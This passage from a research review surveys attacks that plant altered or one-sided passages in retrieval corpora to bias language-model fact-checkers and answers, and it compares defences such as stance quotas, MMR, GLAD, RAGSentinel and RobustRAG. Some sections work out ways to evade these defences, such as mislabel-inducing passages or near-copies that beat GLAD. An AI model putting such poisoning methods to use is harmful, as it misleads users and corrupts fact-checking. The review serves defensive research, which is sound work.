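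Filters also lose or misread passages when nobody is trying to fool them. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested a filter that chooses five passages by stance for questions on controversial topics. Even with no attack, at least one of the five had the wrong label in 23.3% of questions in one test and 30.5% in another. Answers to these questions were clearly more biased in only one of six comparisons, though the groups were small enough to hide a moderate effect. The error rates cover only the passages that the filter kept, not useful ones that it wrongly rejected.

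### Rewriting text until the label changes

*Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2024) introduced BODEGA, a benchmark that tests classifiers against attackers who can try unlimited versions of a text and see a numerical score for each. Its fact-checking part uses 405 FEVER claims joined to their evidence, and the classifier has to decide whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim.

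An attack is only meaningful if the text keeps its meaning, so BODEGA multiplies three numbers:

$$\text{score} = \text{label changed (0 or 1)} \times \text{similarity in meaning} \times \text{similarity in characters}$$

BERT-ATTACK, the strongest of eight attack methods on this task, finds influential words and uses BERT to suggest replacements. It changed the label in an average of 83% of cases across four classifiers, after about 153 attempts per example. A method that altered individual characters changed the label in 31% of cases.

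The real success rate is lower, because some of the edits changed the facts. Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring fact-checking examples from BERT-ATTACK against the weakest classifier and found that five significantly changed the meaning. One changed the claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is a 1986 film to say 1987, so a new label was correct. Eight others made only typographical changes. In one of these, replacing a comma with a question mark in the evidence about the director Sabbir Khan changed the label.

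More accurate classifiers were not always less vulnerable to attack. Gemma 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, had an F1 of 0.97 on unaltered text after fine-tuning, compared with 0.94 for BERT. But when attackers tried to make refuting evidence look like support, the best attack scored 0.52 against Gemma and 0.41 against BERT. The gap was smaller when attackers could aim to change the label in either direction, with scores of 0.58 for Gemma and 0.53 for BERT.

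Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, limited the attacker to 50 attempts because few online services would let someone test hundreds of versions of the same text. In their attack, TREPAT, a language model rewrites each part of the text in a less formal style. One version submits these rewrites whole, while the other splits them into separate changes and combines the ones that most reduce the classifier's confidence in its original label.

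The table shows the percentage of labels changed on BODEGA's fact-checking task. BiLSTM is an older and much smaller type of neural network.

| Classifier | BERT-ATTACK | TREPAT, selected changes | TREPAT, whole rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 33.3 | 57.5 | 79.0 |
| BERT | 30.9 | 44.4 | 64.4 |
| Gemma 2B | 31.9 | 33.3 | 56.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 33.1 | 34.1 | 54.8 |

The limit of 50 attempts cut BERT-ATTACK's success rate from 83% to about a third. It hindered TREPAT's whole rewrites much less. They changed more than half of every classifier's labels, but strayed further from the original meaning. Gemma resisted TREPAT better than BERT did, the reverse of the BODEGA result, so the ranking of classifiers depends on the attack.

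Two linguists compared a sample of TREPAT's edits with those of the best competing method for each classifier. When they had a preference on fact-checking texts, they judged TREPAT's edits better at keeping the meaning 65.8% of the time, but more natural only 40.5% of the time. Some rewrites were clumsy, such as "an american 1986 american movie". Others lost important facts. One claim was that the quarterback Colin Kaepernick started for the San Francisco 49ers, and the original evidence said that the 49ers had selected him. The rewritten evidence no longer named the team, so the classifier's new answer was reasonable.

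These success rates do not apply directly to a stance filter. The attacker could alter both the claim and the evidence, whereas someone who edits a web page controls only the passage. The classifiers also had no neutral label. A filter with a neutral label might be easier to defeat, since the attacker would only have to make the passage seem inconclusive instead of reversing its stance.

Limiting an attacker's attempts would protect a filter only if the attacker had no similar model to practise on. Many filters use published models, which anyone can download and test without limit.

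### Attacks on a stance filter itself

No published experiment appears to have optimised passages against a stand-alone stance filter and then measured which ones it kept. Abdelnabi and Fritz's camouflaging study comes closest, because the attacker's classifier took a claim and one sentence as input, as a stance filter would. But they measured retrieval and KGAT's final verdicts, not how many altered sentences a filter would have discarded.

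*Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection Enhanced by External Knowledge and Reflective Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tests stance models on altered data and reports that the alterations harmed models trained on stance data more than language models prompted to reason step by step. This suggests that a prompted model might make a more robust filter. The evidence is weak, however, because the paper attributes part of the damage to mislabeled texts, which would interfere with training, and someone who edits a web page usually has no control over the classifier's training data.

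The gap may partly reflect how researchers divide the field. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* covers 13 attacks on evidence but leaves out work on NLI and general text classification, where a test of a separate stance classifier would probably appear. It also notes that few studies give the attacker full access to the model that predicts the verdict. Such access is realistic for a stance filter built on a downloadable model.

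## True but one-sided passages and quotas for each side

An attacker can also mislead a system with true passages. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) describes a German newspaper's report on a poll about ARD, a public broadcaster. The newspaper wrote that only half of those surveyed considered ARD's programmes politically balanced and that 22% thought they leaned left, but it omitted the 19% who saw ARD as conservative. Both published figures were correct, but a reader would probably conclude that far more people saw ARD as left-leaning than as conservative.

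Research on human communication, which *JANUS* (2026) reviews, uses the term paltering for misleading people with true statements. Checking each sentence does not catch it, because the text misleads by what it leaves out. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes this as a limit of those methods. AVeriTeC's fourth verdict covers cherry-picked evidence, but *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that language models use such verdicts less often than their instructions allow.

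A stance filter has no reason to discard these passages either, since they are relevant and take a clear side.

### Planting one side of a debate

Yang and colleagues measured the effect on 210 contested questions, five on each of 42 topics, such as whether shops should sell birth control without a prescription. A language model wrote 588 short passages from arguments on ProCon, a website that presents both sides of public debates. Half supported the position in question and half opposed it. Two people checked 252 passages and, after review, judged all of them one-sided and faithful to their sources. This check does not establish that ProCon's arguments are correct.

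The team then planted two to seven passages per topic, all on the same side. Seven passages averaged 18.9% of the arguments available on a topic, but well under 1% of the whole collection of about 52,000 texts. Claude Opus 4.8 answered each question from the five highest-ranked passages. GPT-5-mini labelled each answer +1 if it supported the position, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. The stance score is the average of these labels, excluding refusals and blocked answers.

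Without planted passages, the score was +0.043, meaning that supporting answers outnumbered opposing ones by about 4 percentage points. With supporting passages planted, it rose from +0.115 at the lowest dose, a 6.4% share, to +0.373 at the highest. With opposing passages planted, it fell from −0.129 to −0.325. Even at the highest dose, on average, fewer than two of the five passages Claude read were planted.

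Arguments written by people have similar effects. *MillStone* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) gave nine language models arguments from ProCon. Without any arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It favoured removal every time when it read only arguments for removal, and opposed it 97.2% of the time when it read only arguments against.

The answers may also shift readers' opinions. In *Topic-FlipRAG* (2025), which describes an earlier attack of this kind, 54 students used a question-answering service. On whether people should become vegetarian, students whose service contained manipulated documents had an average score of 0.61 in favour, compared with 0.45 for the other group.

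### One-sided passages and fact-checking

Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, describe a way to find strongly one-sided text without a stance classifier. A language model first writes eight passages with different views on a question. If $E(d)$ is an embedding model's list of numbers for passage $d$, the attacker computes the direction $u$ along which the eight lists vary most. Because all eight passages concern the same question, this direction mostly reflects stance. A passage's position along it is

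$$\mathrm{PS}(d) = u^{\top} E(d)$$

In this form of stance-guided selection, the attacker takes the passage at one extreme and has the model write up to ten more with the same stance but different evidence and wording. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with GPT-5.2's stance ratings on 350 passages.

Wu and Saxena ran an automated fact-checker, WikiCheck, on every sentence. Where it reached a verdict, it rated 73% or 79% of sentences in planted passages as supported, depending on the side, compared with 63% in genuine ones. A filter that removed passages for failing this check would remove genuine passages first. The result is weaker evidence that the planted text was true, because WikiCheck reached no verdict on about 70% of the sentences in each group.

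### Two supporting, two opposing and one neutral

Yang and colleagues' defence combines a stance quota with an added instruction:

1. The retriever ranks 50 passages for the question.
2. A stance classifier labels the top 20 as supporting, opposing or neutral.
3. The rule keeps the two highest-ranked supporting passages, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and the highest-ranked neutral one.
4. If the top 20 contain too few of one kind, the rule looks for more in ranks 21 to 50.
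5. If it still has fewer than five passages, it fills the remaining places by rank, whatever their stance.
6. The instruction warns the language model that the passages may be unbalanced and asks it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side.

The defence limits each side to two places, provided that the labels are right and the search finds enough passages of each kind. It does not try to identify which passages an attacker planted.

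The classifier is a 355-million-parameter RoBERTa model already trained on NLI. Yang and colleagues trained it further on 1,898 passages and a paraphrase of each, and tested it only on topics left out of training, where its macro-F1 was 0.889. It did best on neutral passages, with an F1 of 0.973, and most often erred by confusing support with opposition. The neutral passages all came from Wikipedia and the others from ProCon, so the classifier may have relied partly on differences in style between the sources, although the paraphrases were written in an encyclopedic style, which should reduce this effect.

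The table shows stance scores at the two highest doses. The "instruction only" column keeps the original top five passages.

| Planted side and share | No defence | Instruction only | Quota only | Quota and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support, 14.4% | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| Support, 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Opposition, 14.4% | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
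| Opposition, 18.9% | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

Most of the improvement came from the quota. The instruction alone barely helped when the planted passages opposed the position, presumably because it cannot supply arguments missing from the prompt. Across all four doses and both sides, the full defence moved the score 0.106 to 0.350 closer to zero. The improvement was statistically clear at every dose except the lowest.

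The quota removed only some of the planted passages, lowering their average number among the five from 1.74 to 1.18 when they supported the position and from 1.42 to 0.99 when they opposed it. The larger benefit probably came from the two places it reserved for the other side. Triedman and Shmatikov found that even one contrary argument can greatly change a model's answer. After reading only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, Llama 3.1 405B opposed the law every time. When one argument in favour was added, it opposed the law only 6.7% of the time.

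The defence also worked with four other language models, without any adjustment. These are the scores at the highest dose:

| Model | Support planted: before | Support planted: after | Opposition planted: before | Opposition planted: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | +0.063 | −0.424 | −0.034 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.318 | +0.045 | −0.095 | +0.019 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 | +0.053 | −0.353 | −0.005 |
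| Llama-4-Maverick | +0.495 | +0.058 | −0.314 | +0.043 |

Gemma is the one unclear case, because planted opposition had moved it so little. After the attack from the supporting side, all four models still leaned slightly towards support. Yang and colleagues do not know why. The models may already lean that way. When Triedman and Shmatikov tested five models on all 107 ProCon issues, each favoured the "pro" answer on most of them before reading any arguments.

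The defence adds little computing time and makes no extra calls to a large language model. Labelling 20 passages took 89 milliseconds on a graphics processor, about 1.5% of the time Claude took to write an answer. On an ordinary processor it took just under a second, or about 16% of that time. Labelling all 50 passages took 338 milliseconds on the graphics processor and 3.8 seconds on the ordinary one.

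The defense also did no visible harm when nothing had been planted. GPT-5.4 rated the answers on five-point scales without knowing which system had produced them. With the defense, scores for coverage of the relevant arguments rose from 3.995 to 4.505 and scores for relevance from 4.719 to 4.876, while those for accuracy and support from the sources hardly changed. Two people who rated 50 pairs of answers also preferred the defended system on average.

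### Variety is different from balance

Search engines often avoid repetitive results with a method called maximal marginal relevance (MMR). It builds a list one passage at a time. At each step it adds the passage $d$ that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{Sim}(d,q) - (1-\lambda)\max_{d_j \in S}\mathrm{Sim}(d,d_j)$$

where $q$ is the question, $S$ is the set chosen so far and $\lambda$, here 0.5, sets the trade-off. The first term rewards relevance and the second penalises similarity to passages already on the list.

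Yang and colleagues compared MMR with the quota and with a random choice of five from the top 20, all without the added instruction. The table gives the average number of planted passages among the five, followed by the stance score.

| Selection rule | Support planted | Opposition planted |
|---|---|---|
| Top five by rank | 1.74; +0.373 | 1.42; −0.325 |
| Random five | 1.27; +0.330 | 1.15; −0.234 |
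| MMR | 1.05; +0.197 | 0.90; −0.148 |
| Quota | 1.18; +0.153 | 0.99; +0.038 |

MMR selected the fewest planted passages, but it left more bias than the quota did when the attacker planted opposition, because genuine passages can be one-sided too. Suppose one planted passage opposes school uniforms on grounds of cost, and two genuine ones oppose them on grounds of freedom and comfort. MMR can select all three because their content differs, so opposing passages may outnumber supporting ones three to one. Under the quota, the planted passage takes one of the two places for opposition, and the count stays at two each.

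This explanation is plausible, but the study does not report how many genuine passages on each side MMR selected. The quota method could also choose from the top 50 passages, while MMR had only the top 20, which may account for some of the quota's advantage. When the attacker planted support, the difference between the two methods was too small to be clear.

Wu and Saxena also describe MMR as largely ineffective against their attack, and say the same of a reranker that uses NLI to detect disagreement between passages. They deliberately vary the evidence and style of their planted passages, which helps the passages get past MMR's penalty on similarity. Their own defence, BiasDef, filters passages by the distribution of stance scores in the retrieved set. They report that it reduced the bias in answers by a factor of 2.5 to 8.6.

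### Wrong labels and missing passages

A quota relies on stance labels, which can be wrong. Wrong labels were clearly associated with more bias in only one comparison, which used the quota without the instruction after the attacker had planted opposition. Answers there leaned towards the attacker by 0.143 on questions with a labelling error and away from the attacker by 0.094 on the rest. With the instruction added, the gap shrank and was no longer clear. The questions with errors may have differed from the rest in other ways.

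On one question, about electronic voting machines, a classification error made the quota backfire. The top 20 passages included seven against the machines, more than enough to fill the two places reserved for opposition. But two planted passages supported the machines by attacking online voting as the alternative, and the classifier labelled both as opposing, apparently because of words such as "condemns" and "disaster". These two filled the reserved places, so none of the five passages opposed the machines, and four were planted, up from three without the defence.

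In another case, the classifier labelled the passages correctly but found no neutral one about selling birth control without a prescription, even down to rank 50. A third supporting passage therefore took the fifth place, and the answer supported such sales. None of the five passages was planted. The rule failed to fill its quota in 10 of 420 cases, all on this topic or standardised testing, and always for lack of a neutral passage.

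### Attacks that the study did not try

Yang and colleagues did not write their passages to fool the classifier, which labelled 90.5% of them correctly. An attacker who knew about the quota could fool it more often. The voting-machine passages suggest a method in which the attacker argues for one side entirely by attacking the alternatives, tries several versions on a similar classifier, and plants those it labels as opposing that side. If this worked, passages arguing for one side could fill the places reserved for both.

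*Confundo* (2026) shows that attackers can train a text generator to optimize a classifier's score. Its generator was trained on scores from one sentiment classifier, and the poisoned text it produced made answers to ProCon questions more negative, as measured by a second sentiment classifier. Sentiment is a cruder target than stance, but the same method could apply to a stance classifier.

An attacker could also exploit the quota without causing any wrong labels, because the rule picks passages by rank and ignores the quality of their arguments. An attacker who wants support to win could plant two weak opposing passages that match the question closely enough to displace the best genuine ones. The language model would then receive two passages on each side, but only the supporting side would have a serious case. No experiment has tested this attack.

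The stance score also has a weakness, because a system that gave only one-sided answers, half for each side, would score zero. The improved coverage of arguments suggests that this did not happen, but Yang and colleagues measured coverage only when there was no attack. Supplying both sides also doesn't guarantee that an answer will mention them. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave Qwen 0.8B, a very small model, two documents with incompatible answers and told it to describe any disagreement, which it did only 35.3% of the time. Larger models probably do better.

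### Quotas on settled questions

Yang and colleagues restrict their method to questions with no single accepted answer, where evidence supports several positions. Most fact-checking deals with other questions, for which a quota for each side can help the false one.

Suppose a search on the claim that Schindler's List received no awards returns 14 genuine passages that mention its awards, four neutral passages, and two planted ones, at ranks 15 and 19, that say it won nothing. An ordinary top five would contain neither planted passage, but the quota would fetch both, along with two genuine ones. The AVeriTeC baseline's rule would then return "conflicting". A verifier that added up probabilities, using the values from the earlier worked example, would get 1.90 for support and 1.60 for opposition, and would accept the false claim.

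The quota also makes the attacker's task easier. A planted passage no longer has to outrank the genuine evidence, because a place in the top 50 is enough if no better passage supports the claim. But if planted passages filled the whole top five, the quota would bring back two genuine ones. The quota therefore helps when planted text dominates the results and hurts when it is rare. It makes little difference for an obscure claim that no genuine passage addresses, since the last step fills empty places by rank.

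Journalists call a version of this problem false balance, which *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as presenting an established finding and its fringe rejection as comparably credible. One of Wu and Saxena's examples of a successful attack comes close to false balance. When asked whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents, a model first describes an established safety record, but after the attack it gives weight to some experts' concerns. A strict quota would reserve two places for those concerns even without an attacker.

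False balance affects people even when they have complete information. The experiments in *Can journalistic "false balance" distort public perception of consensus in expert opinion?* (2016) showed participants comments from two experts who disagreed, along with a complete count of the experts on each side. Seeing the disagreement can still lead people to overestimate how divided the experts are, the University of Waterloo reports. Emphasising the consensus may help, however. In a study of climate coverage described by Northwestern University (2022), it reduced the weight readers gave to people who deny climate change.

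Language models may not share this weakness, but the evidence is indirect. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* found that three open models did not drift towards false balance when a user sounded sceptical of established science. That test changed the user's tone and did not examine the effect of changing the evidence, as a quota does.

An alternative to equal quotas is to represent each view in proportion to its support. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) summarises Wikipedia's neutrality policy this way: articles should represent significant viewpoints in proportion and avoid exaggerating fringe ones. But if a program estimates the proportions by counting retrieved passages, an attacker can inflate a view's share by planting more of them. An equal quota resists planting because it ignores how many passages each side has, but this also creates false balance.

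A system could instead start by identifying the type of disagreement among its sources. For *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), experts sorted 458 search queries by whether and why their results disagreed. An answer should summarize the views neutrally when opinions differ, but disregard a source that is wrong. On contested questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded appropriately 36.2% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 87.9% of the time when the prompt included the correct type of disagreement.

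Identifying the type of conflict is the hard part. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) points out that even people can disagree about whether a question is contested. Cattan and colleagues' data contain only five cases of misinformation, so Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, made 96 more by changing one search result to give a wrong answer to a settled question. Gemini 3.8 Flash classified 52.1% of these as misinformation, 28% as having no conflict, and the remaining 20% as having some other cause, such as outdated information or a difference of opinion. Any question misclassified as a difference of opinion would go to the quota, which would reserve places for the false answer.

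## Checks that can be added to a stance filter

A stance filter compares each passage only with the claim. Other checks compare the passages with one another, look at who wrote them, or change how the verifier reads them. Most of these checks come from research on question answering. None of the studies described here tested its check with a stance filter, so how well the two would work together is partly guesswork.

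### Agreement among passages

Planted passages about the same claim often resemble one another, because they all have to match the claim and give the same wrong answer. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) describes RAGDefender, a filter based on this assumption. For simple questions, it splits the retrieved passages into two clusters and picks out the most distinctive words across all of them. If more than half of the passages contain most of those words, it uses the size of the larger cluster as its estimate of the number of planted passages. Otherwise, it uses the size of the smaller one. It then finds the most similar pairs of passages and removes the passages that appear in those pairs most often. In a test with four planted passages for every genuine one, RAGDefender cut an attack's success rate against Google's Gemini from 89% to 2%.

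*TrustRAG* (2025) describes a filter that also sorts passages into two clusters and looks for a suspiciously dense one. A single planted passage doesn't form a cluster, so in that case the filter compares the passages' wording. It then checks the remaining passages against the language model's internal knowledge.

Genuine reports on the same subject also resemble each other, so a filter like this can discard far too many of them. *CamoDocs* (2026) reports a test of TrustRAG on questions about fictional content, which a model can answer only from the retrieved documents. With no attack, TrustRAG removed 91.48% of the documents, and accuracy fell from 29.13% to 5.79%.

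### False evidence that varies

Qazi and colleagues tested both filters on planted sentences that differ from one another. Their language model wrote five sentences per claim, using tactics that depended on the claim's label. The five tactics against true claims are those in the earlier Amazon example. Another five are ways to invent support for false claims, and five more are ways to remove the nuance from partly true claims so that they look plainly true or plainly false.

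The team added these sentences to the evidence for two datasets, RAWFC and LIAR-RAW, where they made up 3.1% and 7.4% of the total, respectively. Because they closely matched the claims, they filled up to 35.2% of the places in the search results. On LIAR-RAW, which has six possible verdicts, the verifier's F1 fell from 0.280 to 0.148, a relative loss of 46.9%. The largest loss on RAWFC, which has three verdicts, was 15.2%. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

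The study planted sentences only in the training evidence and tested the verifier on clean evidence. It therefore measures damage to what the verifier learned rather than the effect of poisoning at the moment of checking. In training, a true claim came with invented denials but kept the label "true", so the verifier may have learned to discount evidence or even to take it to mean the opposite. A verifier trained on clean evidence might do better or worse when it is first given a planted passage.

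Qazi and colleagues' own filter, GLAD, reverses RAGDefender's assumption. It expects genuine sentences about a claim to share facts and vocabulary, so that planted ones stand out. It takes the top $k = 20$ sentences and keeps the ten least suspicious. The first of its two scores is high for a sentence $e_i$ whose embedding $v_i$ is unlike the others:

$$S_{\text{geo}}(e_i) = 1 - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

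For the second score, GLAD sorts the sentences into three clusters by their words and two-word phrases, and treats the largest cluster as genuine:

$$S_{\text{lex}}(e_i) = 0.6\, d(e_i, c^*) + 0.4 \left(1 - \frac{|C(e_i)|}{k}\right)$$

Here $d(e_i, c^*)$ is the sentence's distance from the centre of the largest cluster, and $|C(e_i)|$ is the size of the sentence's own cluster. GLAD rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 and averages them.

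The table shows the percentage of planted sentences that each filter removed, and the verifier's F1 on LIAR-RAW. The ranges and paired figures cover two retrievers, and all results are averages over five runs.

| Filter | Removed, RAWFC | Removed, LIAR-RAW | F1, LIAR-RAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no filter | – | – | 0.271; 0.266 |
| Attack, no filter | – | – | 0.140; 0.133 |
| TrustRAG | 68–72 | 54–55 | 0.201; 0.226 |
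| RAGDefender | 27–29 | 35–38 | 0.151; 0.137 |
| GLAD's first score alone | 74–78 | 57–58 | 0.198; 0.205 |
| GLAD's second score alone | 17–18 | 25–27 | 0.158; 0.139 |
| GLAD | 85–86 | 70–72 | 0.236; 0.239 |

A filter that discarded 10 of the 20 sentences at random would remove half of the planted ones on average. GLAD's 70% to 86% is clearly better than that, but less impressive than it first seems. RAGDefender's rate dropped from a reported 94% to between 27% and 38%, which is worse than random selection. This is probably because the varied tactics made the planted sentences less alike, so the sentences that most resembled each other were genuine.

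GLAD recovered 73% and 80% of the lost F1 on LIAR-RAW. On RAWFC, the attack lowered F1 by only about 0.04 in these runs, roughly as much as the results varied from run to run, so the recovery figures there mean little. Without an attack, GLAD changed F1 by at most 0.012.

The attacker in this study did not know about GLAD, and one model wrote all the planted text. An attacker who knew about GLAD could probably beat its first score by planting the near-copies that RAGDefender is designed to detect. Suppose five of the 20 sentences are planted and have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, while every other pair has a similarity of 0.60. Each planted sentence then has an average similarity of 0.67 to the other sentences, and each genuine one has an average of 0.60, so the first score would rate every genuine sentence as more suspicious than the planted ones.

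### Shifts in a model's internal state

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, look for outliers inside a model instead of in the text. Their filter works in four steps:

1. A small model reads the question alone, and then the question with each passage. The change in the model's internal numbers is that passage's shift.
2. The filter subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the shared topic. What is left, $z_i$, should reflect the answer that the passage gives, which the team calls its factual stance.
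3. It finds the point with the smallest total distance to all the passages, $c = \arg\min_x \sum_i \lVert x - z_i \rVert$. A few extreme passages can drag an average a long way, but they move this point much less.
4. It scores each passage by how far its direction differs from that of $c$ and of its nearest neighbours, and keeps at most half of the passages.

Quan and colleagues prove that the filter keeps no planted passages under certain conditions, mainly that fewer than half of the passages are planted and that the planted passages' shifts are clearly separate from those of the genuine passages. A defender cannot confirm this separation without already knowing which passages are planted.

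With one planted passage among ten, attacks succeeded 3% to 11% of the time with the filter, compared with 24% to 65% without a defence. The filter sometimes discarded useful passages. Without an attack, it left Mistral 7B's accuracy on one question set at 82%, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 86% to 72%.

With two planted passages, the attack's success rate stayed below 14%. With four of the ten passages planted, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one. The planted passages were still a minority, so the system had probably already failed to separate them from the genuine ones.

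The team also tested attackers who knew how the filter worked but could not query the small model. These attackers did only slightly better, and on one question set their success rate rose from 8% to at most 11%. Real attackers might do better still, because they could download the small model, BGE-M3, for free and query it.

### Three checks in a row

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines three checks. The first sorts the passages into three clusters and keeps the largest. The second discards any passage whose first 20 tokens nearly repeat the question, as passages made by the PoisonedRAG attack do. In the third, a language model answers the question from memory and rejects passages that strongly contradict its answer.

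On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 67% of the time without a defence. Used alone, the first check lowered this to 33% and the second lowered it to 4%, while the third had no effect (68%). The first two together lowered it to 3%.

An attacker can evade the second check by rewording the question at the start of each passage. Of five reworded passages per question, an average of 4.97 still reached the top 50 search results, and attacks succeeded 32% of the time against the first two checks. Adding the third check lowered the success rate to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

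The third check depends on the model already knowing the answer. On ten questions about events after its training, the model made no judgement. The check would therefore add little for new claims, which most need checking. The second check could make the filter discard some of the best evidence against a false claim, because a published fact-check may well open by quoting that claim.

### When planted passages are the majority

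A filter that compares passages relies on an assumption about which group is genuine, usually that it is the larger one. Suppose six of ten passages say that a film won no awards, four say that it won seven, and all are equally well written. An attacker could have written either the six or the four. The texts are the same in both cases, so a filter that uses only the texts will make the same choice in both and be wrong in one. If it trusts the majority, an attacker can determine the verdict by planting more passages than there are genuine ones.

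RAGDefender succeeded against a four-to-one majority, but it relies on a different assumption, that planted passages share wording. It might therefore discard a genuine majority that shares wording, such as newspaper articles that reprint the same agency report.

The majority stance can be wrong even without an attack. In Baly and colleagues' Arabic data, more documents agreed with the false claims than disagreed with them, so a filter that kept only the majority stance would tend to remove the refutations.

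A stance filter can also turn a planted minority into a majority, as in the earlier worked example, so a check that relies on an honest majority should run before the filter. How much this helps depends on whether the neutral passages group with the genuine opposing ones, which nobody seems to have tested.

### Separate answers and a vote

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a system that limits the influence of each passage instead of trying to identify the planted ones. It divides the passages into small groups and has the language model answer from each group separately, so a planted passage can corrupt only its own group's answer.

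A simple vote shows how this can lead to a guarantee. Suppose a fact-checker reads ten passages one at a time, and $a$ of them favour the leading verdict while $b$ favour the runner-up. Each planted passage pushes a genuine one out of the top ten, so at worst it takes one vote from the leader and gives one to the runner-up. With $m$ planted passages, the verdict is safe if

$$a - b > 2m$$

If six passages refute a claim, two support it and two do neither, one planted passage cannot change the verdict, but two could produce a tie.

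RobustRAG has to combine written answers, which are harder to count than votes. One version counts each keyword once per answer and passes the common keywords to the language model, which writes the final answer without seeing the passages. Another version combines the groups' probabilities for each next token.

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG mainly on cases where one of ten passages was planted. On a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG was right 71% of the time without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. They could guarantee a right answer to 38% of the questions whatever the attacker wrote, while the ordinary system had no guarantee. In actual attacks, RobustRAG lowered the attacker's success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

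The guarantee holds only if useful genuine passages outnumber planted ones. Neutral passages do not count because they provide no answer. This requirement fits Wu and colleagues' finding that a majority vote made their attack more successful. Kim and colleagues found that an attack still succeeded against RobustRAG 69% of the time when planted passages outnumbered genuine ones four to one.

Reading passages separately also makes it harder to combine them. In Quan and colleagues' tests without an attack, RobustRAG lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy from 73% to 57% on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one passage. RobustRAG would have the same trouble with FEVER's claim about the Rodney King riots. It also takes many calls to the language model, 31 to 36 per question in Bin Munir and colleagues' version.

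Wan and colleagues tried a similar vote in their study of polluted comments. They divided the comments under a post into groups and ran the detector on each group. For comments invented by a language model, this improved results on an average of about four of the ten datasets. Average performance often fell slightly.

### Detecting machine-written text

If language models write most planted passages, a fact-checker could try to remove machine-written text. Wan and colleagues tested two general-purpose detectors, which look for statistical signs of generation and need no training examples. On average, the two detectors gave a random machine-written comment a higher score than a random human-written one 74.1% and 80.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The comments were short, which makes detection harder.

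A detector trained on the attacker's own type of text did much better, averaging over 99%, but it transferred poorly to other types. When Wan and colleagues trained it on newly invented comments and tested it on rewritten ones, its average F1 was 68.35%.

Watermarks are hidden patterns that a language model adds as it writes. They would be more reliable if every model used them, but an attacker can run a model that does not.

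Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would become less useful as more honest writers use language models. Suppose a hypothetical evidence corpus contains 1,000 honest passages and 20 planted, machine-written ones. If language models wrote 10% of the honest passages, the detector would flag 120 passages, 17% of them planted. If language models wrote half of the honest passages, it would flag 520, only 4% of them planted, and removing everything it flagged would discard half of the honest passages.

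Detectors also miss attacks that involve little or no generated text, such as repeating a genuine comment or changing a single date in a genuine article.

### Sources, independence and other claims

A reader who doubts a passage can check who published it. Schlichtkrull's experiment with misleading documents suggests that language models respond strongly to information about the source. When the 19 models saw only the documents, they passed along nearly nine in ten of them. On average, this fell to 39% when they also saw a refutation, to 15% when they instead saw a critical note about the source, and to about 5% when they saw both. The source note worked better than the refutation for every model.

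These notes were accurate and supplied in advance, but a real system has to find information about each source itself. Schlichtkrull suggests a second round of retrieval for this. An attacker could also plant false text for this second round to find. If models put so much weight on a critical note, a few invented ones about an honest newspaper might be enough to make them distrust it.

Attackers can also take over a source's good reputation. Qazi and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration that someone could insert content into widely used datasets for under $60 by exploiting expired web domains and the timing of Wikipedia snapshots. A reliability score attached to a domain name would presumably pass to whoever buys the domain.

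*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen et al.) looks for a large set of documents that do not contradict one another, giving priority to those from more reliable sources. Shen et al. prove that this method withstands a limited number of planted documents under certain assumptions. When there are too many search results to find the best set quickly, a faster version draws samples of documents, favouring reliable ones, and combines the resulting answers. The method could suit a stance filter, because a classifier for support and opposition can also be trained to label contradictions between documents. However, it depends on good reliability scores, which are hardest to obtain for new sites.

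The independence of sources also matters, since ten copies of one report are little better than one. A fact-checker could count each publisher once, or treat near-identical texts as a single passage. This would stop the crudest repetition, but it would be less effective against an attacker who has many websites and can use a language model to write a different version for each.

A fact-checker could also test a passage's other statements. Grover's article about Starrcade called it a monthly event, which a fact-checker could have refuted without settling when the event began. A passage with several such errors deserves less trust. The method fails when everything else in the passage is true, as in a genuine article with one altered fact. It is also of little use on single planted sentences, which contain almost nothing else to check.

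### Looking for contradictions

Developers can also tell the language model to watch for conflicting evidence. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested two prompts of this kind on questions from SciFact and Natural Questions. One told the model to check the documents for contradictions, ignore suspicious information and prefer "I don't know" when sources conflicted. The other first asked the model whether the documents were dangerous or safe. If it judged them dangerous, it answered from its own knowledge.

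| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Check for contradictions | 24% |
| Judge the documents first | 10% |
| Cordon-MAS | 0% |

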